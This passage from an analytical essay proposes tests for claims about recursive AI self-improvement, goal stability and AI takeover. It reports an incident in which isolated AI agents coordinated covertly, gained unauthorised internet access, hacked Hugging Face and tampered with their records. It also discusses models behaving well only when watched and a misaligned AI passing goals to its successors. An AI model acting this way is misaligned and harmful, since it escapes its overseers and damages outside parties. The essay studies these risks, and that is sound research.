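*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that AI can keep up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Companies will not stop buying chips to test this, so the practical test is whether progress speeds up while computing power grows at its usual rate. According to METR, Anthropic has passed this test once.

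Each new generation of models needs the same check. Claude Mythos was ahead of the trend, but Todd noted that it cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a much larger model. A company can bring future progress forward by doing one unusually large training run, but it can't keep doing so. Later models should therefore fall back towards the old trend if size was the cause, and stay above it if AI assistance was.

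Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the feedback would have to be. On their rough calibration, each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, each point has made it about 9% more productive. At 14 points a year, that multiplies research productivity by about 3.3 annually, compared with about 7 at the 15% threshold. They say the gain per point has been rising lately, so repeating the estimate for each generation of models would show whether it is approaching 15%. However, the 9% comes from reported gains in engineers' productivity, which may be far from the real ones.

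They list better data that companies could feasibly publish. The most important items are how fast algorithms are improving, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how companies divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems.

Companies could also report how long each cycle takes, which Ord considers neglected. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more, and that there is no direct evidence on how much such delays would slow progress. If the time between models fell from six months to three and then to six weeks, and the gains per model did not shrink, that would be strong evidence for acceleration. If the time stayed at three months, progress could speed up only through larger gains per model.

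### Giving researchers more or less computing power

Whitfill and Wu's estimates from company records conflict on whether labour can replace computing power. One reason to distrust both estimates is that companies choose their staff and computers together. A company with promising ideas may hire more staff and buy more computers, so its records can't show what either would have achieved alone. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill therefore suggest randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and comparing how much they innovate.

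The budgets would have to differ enormously. The table shows how much of a team's research effort remains after it loses computing power. It uses the same model as the earlier example, with labour and computing power weighted equally.

| Computing power left | Easy to replace (σ = 2) | Middle case (σ = 1) | Hard to replace (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 56% | 50% | 40% |
| One thirtieth | 35% | 18% | 6% |
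| One hundredth | 30% | 10% | 2% |

If a company cut budgets to a quarter, it would have to distinguish 56% from 40%, which is hard because some teams produce far more than others anyway. Cutting budgets to a hundredth would give a much clearer answer, but no company is likely to do that to many of its best researchers.

*RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment in which an AI research agent gets a fixed budget to spend on generating data, training models and evaluating them. When the money runs out, the software stops even a training run already under way. An experimenter can change only the budget and see how the agent's results change.

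*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) has data of this kind from 312 runs by AI coding agents. Runs that used more of their computing budget scored higher, with a correlation of 0.55 among runs by the same agent on the same model. But the agents decided how much to use, and an agent may continue because its search is going well. Among runs that used more than three quarters of the budget, the correlation was only 0.12 and could easily have been zero. An experiment would have to set the amount of computing power at random to show whether using more causes better results.

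Ho and Whitfill also want to test how well ideas that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. If researchers can judge an idea from a run a thousandth of full size, they can try a thousand times as many ideas. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this ratio affects whether an explosion is possible only if it improves. A laboratory could test whether it is improving by giving each new model the results of the same small runs and asking it which of fifty ideas will work at full size. In some situations, according to Chan and colleagues, AI can already predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed.

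The sources of past efficiency gains would also be useful evidence. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured gain may come from a handful of changes that help more as training runs grow. Gains from these changes would stop growing if computing power did, so the bottleneck objection would be stronger if they made up a large share of the total.

Few organisations could gather this evidence because, as Ho and Whitfill acknowledge, testing an idea at the largest scale takes enough computing power to train a leading model. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned the whole approach and preferred to study what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for so much data or its difficulty in learning on the job. That work would help to predict when AI can take over from human researchers. It wouldn't show whether the gains would compound, because a laboratory could automate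 every research task and still find that its gains faded.

### Judgement and results in the world

Chan and colleagues say a key question is how far the recent gains from training on checkable tasks will extend to other fields. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI gets much better at AI research but not at other economically valuable work. In that case, the self-improvement step would hold but the scaling step would fail.

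To test this, a developer could train several generations of models mainly on checkable tasks and then ask them questions that require judgement, such as why an experiment failed or which of two research directions deserves funding. The developer should fix the questions in advance and keep them secret. Experts could grade the models' answers alongside answers from people, without knowing which were which, and in some cases the developer could run the experiments to see which answers were right.

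Results so far are mixed. AI is sometimes good at predicting which ideas will work, but Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks at OpenAI that experienced people can finish in hours or days. A single set of scores can't settle much, since even a critic expects AI to have some judgement. The critic would have much better evidence if several generations of AI improved greatly on checkable tasks but hardly at all on the others.

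Good judgement still wouldn't establish that intelligence brings power. Chan and colleagues accept that supply chains, regulation and slow experiments could hold back even superhuman AI. Economists could look for this by comparing progress in software with progress in fields such as drug development. But the answer might take years, and delays in drug development wouldn't show that AI cyberattacks would be held back too.

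A closer test of AI's power would set it against opponents. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 AI agents security tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained unauthorised internet access and hacked into Hugging Face, an AI company. A critic can accept all this and still doubt that AI could take control from humanity. It would be stronger evidence against the critic if agents kept control of stolen computers for weeks while defenders with equally good AI tried to remove them.

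Governments could run such contests on isolated networks, giving attackers and defenders the same model, and repeat them with each new generation. If the attackers' advantage kept growing, that would count against the argument that defenders will be safe because they have AI too.

### Following a goal into a successor

Both Chan and colleagues and Ord warn that a misaligned AI could corrupt the systems that come after it. The experiments on drift can't show whether this would happen, but a different experiment could:

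1. Developers train a harmless but unusual preference into a model, such as a liking for an old programming language, and measure how often the model acts on it.
2. That model chooses or writes some of the training data for a more capable successor.
3. A model without the preference does the same job for an otherwise identical successor.
4. Developers measure the preference in both successors and then try to train it out of them.

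The comparison matters because the successor might pick up the preference from data that both versions share. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the successor chooses the old language 60% of the time and the comparison model 58%. The older model has then passed on almost nothing. If the figures are 80% and 58%, it has passed something on, but perhaps only because the data it wrote reflected its habits. Developers could check for this by repeating the experiment without telling the older model what the data is for. If the preference survived only when the older model was told, that would be evidence of deliberate protection.

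The last step tests resistance to correction, which matters more for the argument than whether the preference survives. If the preference is harder to remove from the successor that the older model helped to train, even after allowing for its initial strength, the older model may have made it more durable.

Outside researchers could try this on small models fairly cheaply, but the results would be hard to interpret. Defenders could explain a negative result by saying that the model didn't care about programming languages, or wasn't capable enough to protect what it cared about. Critics could dismiss a positive result as an accident of the training method.

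### Why the results may not settle it

Most of the data belongs to the companies, and Anthropic's redactions kept much of METR's evidence from the public. If McCandlish is right that the details would help rivals go faster, publishing some of the facts that would help outsiders judge the danger would also increase that danger.

Private reporting could reduce that conflict. Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report standard measures to governments and independent auditors. They say current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to measure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. But access wouldn't resolve every disagreement, since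 even METR was unsure how to interpret much of what it saw.

Tests also stop measuring progress well once models can answer most of the questions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's full report, says that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have reached their ceiling. Suppose three generations of models score 60%, 90% and 97%. The gains shrink from 30 points to 7, but they would shrink near 100% whether progress was compounding or fading. A harder test would help, but evaluators would have to work out how its scores compare with the old ones.

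Another problem with testing goals is that a model may behave differently when it knows someone is testing it. Like the chess robot, a model with bad goals would have a reason to behave well while people were watching. Suppose a model with good goals passes a test 99% of the time and one with bad goals passes 90% of the time. If both kinds of model were equally likely before the test, a pass raises the probability of good goals only to 52%, while a failure raises the probability of bad goals to 91%. Developers therefore learn much more from a failure than from a pass. They also need reliable records of what the model did, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with theirs.

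Even a perfect measurement today might not apply to much stronger systems. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a self-sustaining acceleration may not last, because the strength of the feedback can change. Ho and Whitfill have a similar worry about the growth model, which economists built for economies where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. The debate is about AI labour growing by orders of magnitude within a few years.

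### Which link can be tested in time?

Researchers can test the self-improvement step soonest. Companies already have much of the data, METR has staff inside Anthropic, and two or three more generations of models might be enough to show whether the pace of progress keeps rising. But the test works only if progress is gradual enough to measure one rise before the next.

Researchers could begin studying goal stability now with small models, but the most important part of the claim concerns systems that understand their own training well enough to protect their goals. Developers can test that part only once they have such a system, and the system may also understand the test.

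The claim that AI could gain decisive power may not be testable before it happens. Staged contests can show whether AI has some of the necessary skills, but a complete test would require an AI to try to defeat everyone who could stop it, and people could not repeat the test if the AI succeeded. No AI has taken over so far, but this is weak evidence against the claim because neither side expects a takeover before AI is far more capable than it is now.
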